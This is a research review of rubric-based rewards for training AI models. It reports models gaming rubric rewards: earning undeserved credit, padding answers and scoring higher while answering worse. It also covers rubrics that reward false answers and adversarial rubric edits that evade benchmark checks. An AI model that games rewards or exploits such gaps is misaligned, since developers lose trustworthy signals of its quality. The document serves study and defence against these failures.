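Newer rubrics also help AI reviewers choose between two finished answers. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, wrote short rubrics by analyzing why people had preferred one answer to another. Their best version averaged 88.3% accuracy across three benchmarks, compared with 81.4% for the best conventional reward model they listed. But nobody had written those answers to please the reviewer, so the result doesn't show how reliable such rubrics would remain if they were used as rewards in training.

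Viswanathan and colleagues' checklist training succeeded, but early on their model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. They added to every checklist an item requiring a direct response without off-topic material, and gave that item the maximum weight.

### Higher scores and worse answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the reviewer's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong AI reviewer. Every 25 training steps, three leading models from different companies checked the rubric items for which the model in training had newly earned credit.

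With the weak reviewer, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong reviewer, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The strong reviewer therefore helped a great deal, but the model still learned some things that earned undeserved credit.

Items with several parts accounted for 36% of the 53,447 wrong credits. Given the item "ask the baby's age and advise urgent care if under three months", a reviewer might pass an answer that only asks the age. Reviewers already had instructions to pass an item only if the answer met every part, so a clearer instruction may not fix this. Splitting the item would prevent that mistake, but the answer could then earn a point for the easy half. In most of the remaining cases, the reviewer either credited something the answer had only implied, or accepted content on roughly the right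 topic.

The rubric's gaps caused problems even with the strong reviewer. In medicine, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to items that rewarded answers for containing something, and under 9% went to items that checked whether claims were true or penalized unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it might mislead or ramble.

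All these judges were AI models, so they may share blind spots. But judges without a rubric tend to favor long answers, so their preference for the shorter, untrained ones is more convincing.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal and traced part of it to adding up the points. The researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics, then had an AI model grade its answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. One set resembled the training rubrics. The other, written by physicians and held out of training, covers matters such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

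| Training reward | Score on criteria like those in training | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Items scored separately and added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with answers limited to half the length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same items in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same items, with one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

A developer who saw only the first column of scores would conclude that training had worked. The model trained on summed item scores answered a question about a baby with a fever in more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Neither limiting the length nor weighting the items differently helped much.

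The problem was visible in the reward before any training. Deleting the most important advice from an answer lowered its reward by 0.9 points, and a harmless paraphrase raised it by about as much. Grouping the items removed some of the incentive to collect easy points, but recovered only about a third of the loss. Even when an answer had to satisfy the whole rubric to earn any reward, the score on the physicians' criteria reached only 36.9. That fits Mahmoud and colleagues' view that much of the problem comes from what rubrics leave out.

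Training on rubrics doesn't always do this kind of damage. In the same study, a comparable measure fell less in science and dialogue, and rose by 16 points in creative and practical writing. The researchers couldn't explain the improvement in writing. Training on the medical data also did no harm when the model imitated sample answers instead of earning rubric points, and its score on the physicians' criteria rose to 66.3.

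### Rubrics that reward false answers

A rubric written by a model may contain a mistake that makes a false answer score better than an honest one. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 tasks in which the supplied documents can't support the conclusion the user demands. One task asked for a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no trials of whether it prevents infection and gave no such probability, so an honest answer would explain that. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet treated the absence of trials as a probability of zero. An answer that claimed 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

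The researchers tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer intended to score as high as possible, and Claude Haiku graded the answer. Opus then compared the answer with a previously prepared statement of what the documents supported. A rubric failed if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. Opus 5's own rubrics failed on 8% of tasks and GPT-5.4-mini's on 26%, with the others in between.

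On 45 particularly hard tasks, the failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%, but rubrics based on the prepared statements, which effectively supplied the answers, never failed. A rubric can therefore reward honesty on these tasks, although a developer would first have to know which tasks are impossible. Telling three of the models to write rubrics that reward faithfulness to the evidence lowered their failure rates from 36% to 22%, 42% to 36%, and 67% to 49%. Only the last change was statistically significant, and only before correction for testing three models.

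The percentages also depend heavily on which model judges whether an answer is dishonest. For one set of 45 rubrics and answers, the failure rate was 33% with Opus as the judge, 67% with a Gemini model and 76% with a GPT model. Nobody trained a model on these rubrics. The experiment shows what a capable model can gain by studying a rubric, but training might take longer to find the same weakness or never find it.

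### When the rubric is edited

Someone can also change the rubric instead of the work. Developers often revise a rubric, check on a benchmark that the AI reviewer still agrees with human labels, and then use the rubric on other work. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested whether that check is enough by searching for edits that kept agreement on the benchmark about the same or better while lowering it as far as possible on a second set of cases.

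The largest effect came when the reviewer had to choose the less harmful of two responses. Agreement with human labels rose slightly on the benchmark, from 68.6% to 70.6%, but fell 27.9 percentage points on the second set, from 82.6% to 54.7%, which is not far above guessing. The largest fall for helpfulness was 9.5 points. The edited rubrics didn't look suspicious, and people and AI models tended to prefer them to the originals in small blind comparisons.

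The 27.9 points came from a deliberate search that used labelled examples from the second set. When the researchers optimized a rubric only for the benchmark, agreement on the second set changed by −4.7 to +2.4 points. Ordinary revision can therefore do some harm by accident, but the 27.9 points measure the harm a motivated editor could do.

Smaller shifts still matter when a developer trains a model on the reviewer's verdicts. In two settings where agreement had fallen by 7.1 and 9.5 points, models trained with the edited rubric won only about 40% to 42% of comparisons against models trained with the original, as scored by a separate AI judge.

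### Safeguards and their evidence

**Rotating the items** is the safeguard that has been tested most directly. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly removed about 30% or 50% of the rubric items at each training step and graded every answer to a prompt on the same remaining items. A habit that satisfies only one item then earns nothing when that item is removed. Every 20 steps, a stronger AI reviewer that played no part in the training graded the models on outside questions. The scores below are for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on science rubrics.

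| Items removed at each step | Best score during training | Average over steps 400–600 | Fall from the best score by step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 21.5 |
| About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 18.0 |
| About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 16.4 |

The late average improved by seven points, but all three models still got much worse after their peak. In medicine, the largest improvement was three points. Rotation is worth using because it takes almost no extra effort, but every item eventually returns, so the model can still learn to exploit it.

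A developer can use measures separate from the training score to decide when to stop. In the table, stopping the ordinary run near its peak, around step 200, would have kept a score of about 67, while rotating the items and continuing left an average of 57. The training score did not show when to stop. Yang and colleagues' stronger reviewer cost about 20 times as much as the one used in training, so they could afford it only for occasional checks.

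Mahmoud and colleagues tested a measure that doesn't need outside judges. The model writes answers with the rubric included in its instructions, and a program calculates how likely the same model would be to write them without seeing the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this measure and the outside judges' score peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The measure could help a developer decide when to stop training, but it can't detect a problem that the rubric omits.

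**Hidden items** have worked for detecting hacking. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the physicians' criteria exposed a loss of quality that the training rubric had missed. Hidden items would become less useful if a developer repeatedly used them to pick the best-scoring version of a model, because the picks would gradually favor versions that suit those items. Using one set to pick versions and another for the final test would reduce this problem.

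**Expert grading of a sample** is promising, but none of these studies tested it as a regular check during training. Mahmoud and colleagues did compare their outside judges with human experts, and found that they agreed about as much as experts usually agree with one another. That supports using AI judges for routine checks, but experts might still notice something that all the models miss. If 5% of answers have a serious fault that experts would recognize, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The experts should grade the answers before seeing the rubric.

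Several groups try to fix the rubric or the way its points are combined. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the score to zero if an answer fails an essential item, so points for extras can't make up for the failure. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs weaknesses in a rubric before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) changes the rubric during training in response to the model's answers, and uses a stronger model to look for credit that the content doesn't support. The last two date from October 2026, so other groups have had little time to test them.

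Controlling changes to rubrics matters more if they keep changing during training. Ding and colleagues tested whether three common precautions protected against their edited rubrics. The table shows how many percentage points of agreement the reviewer still lost in the worst harmlessness and helpfulness settings.

| Precaution | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 9.5 |
| Give the reviewer correctly judged examples | 25.3 | 9.0 |
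| Take a majority vote of three AI reviewers | 25.7 | 5.8 |
| Require good results on a second benchmark | 27.9 | 4.3 |

None of these measures was adequate for harmlessness. Voting helped little because the three reviewers used the same rubric and tended to shift in the same direction. The second benchmark did not help because the edited rubric passed it too.

Ding and colleagues recommend auditing individual cases but did not test this. A simple way to do it would be to apply the old and new rubrics to the same sample of real work, then have a person read every case where the verdict changed. This could have exposed the worst edit even without labels. The reviewer chose between two responses, so agreement could fall by 27.9 points only if at least 27.9% of its choices changed. In a sample of 100 cases, a person would expect to find about 28 or more changed verdicts after an edit that looked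 minor.
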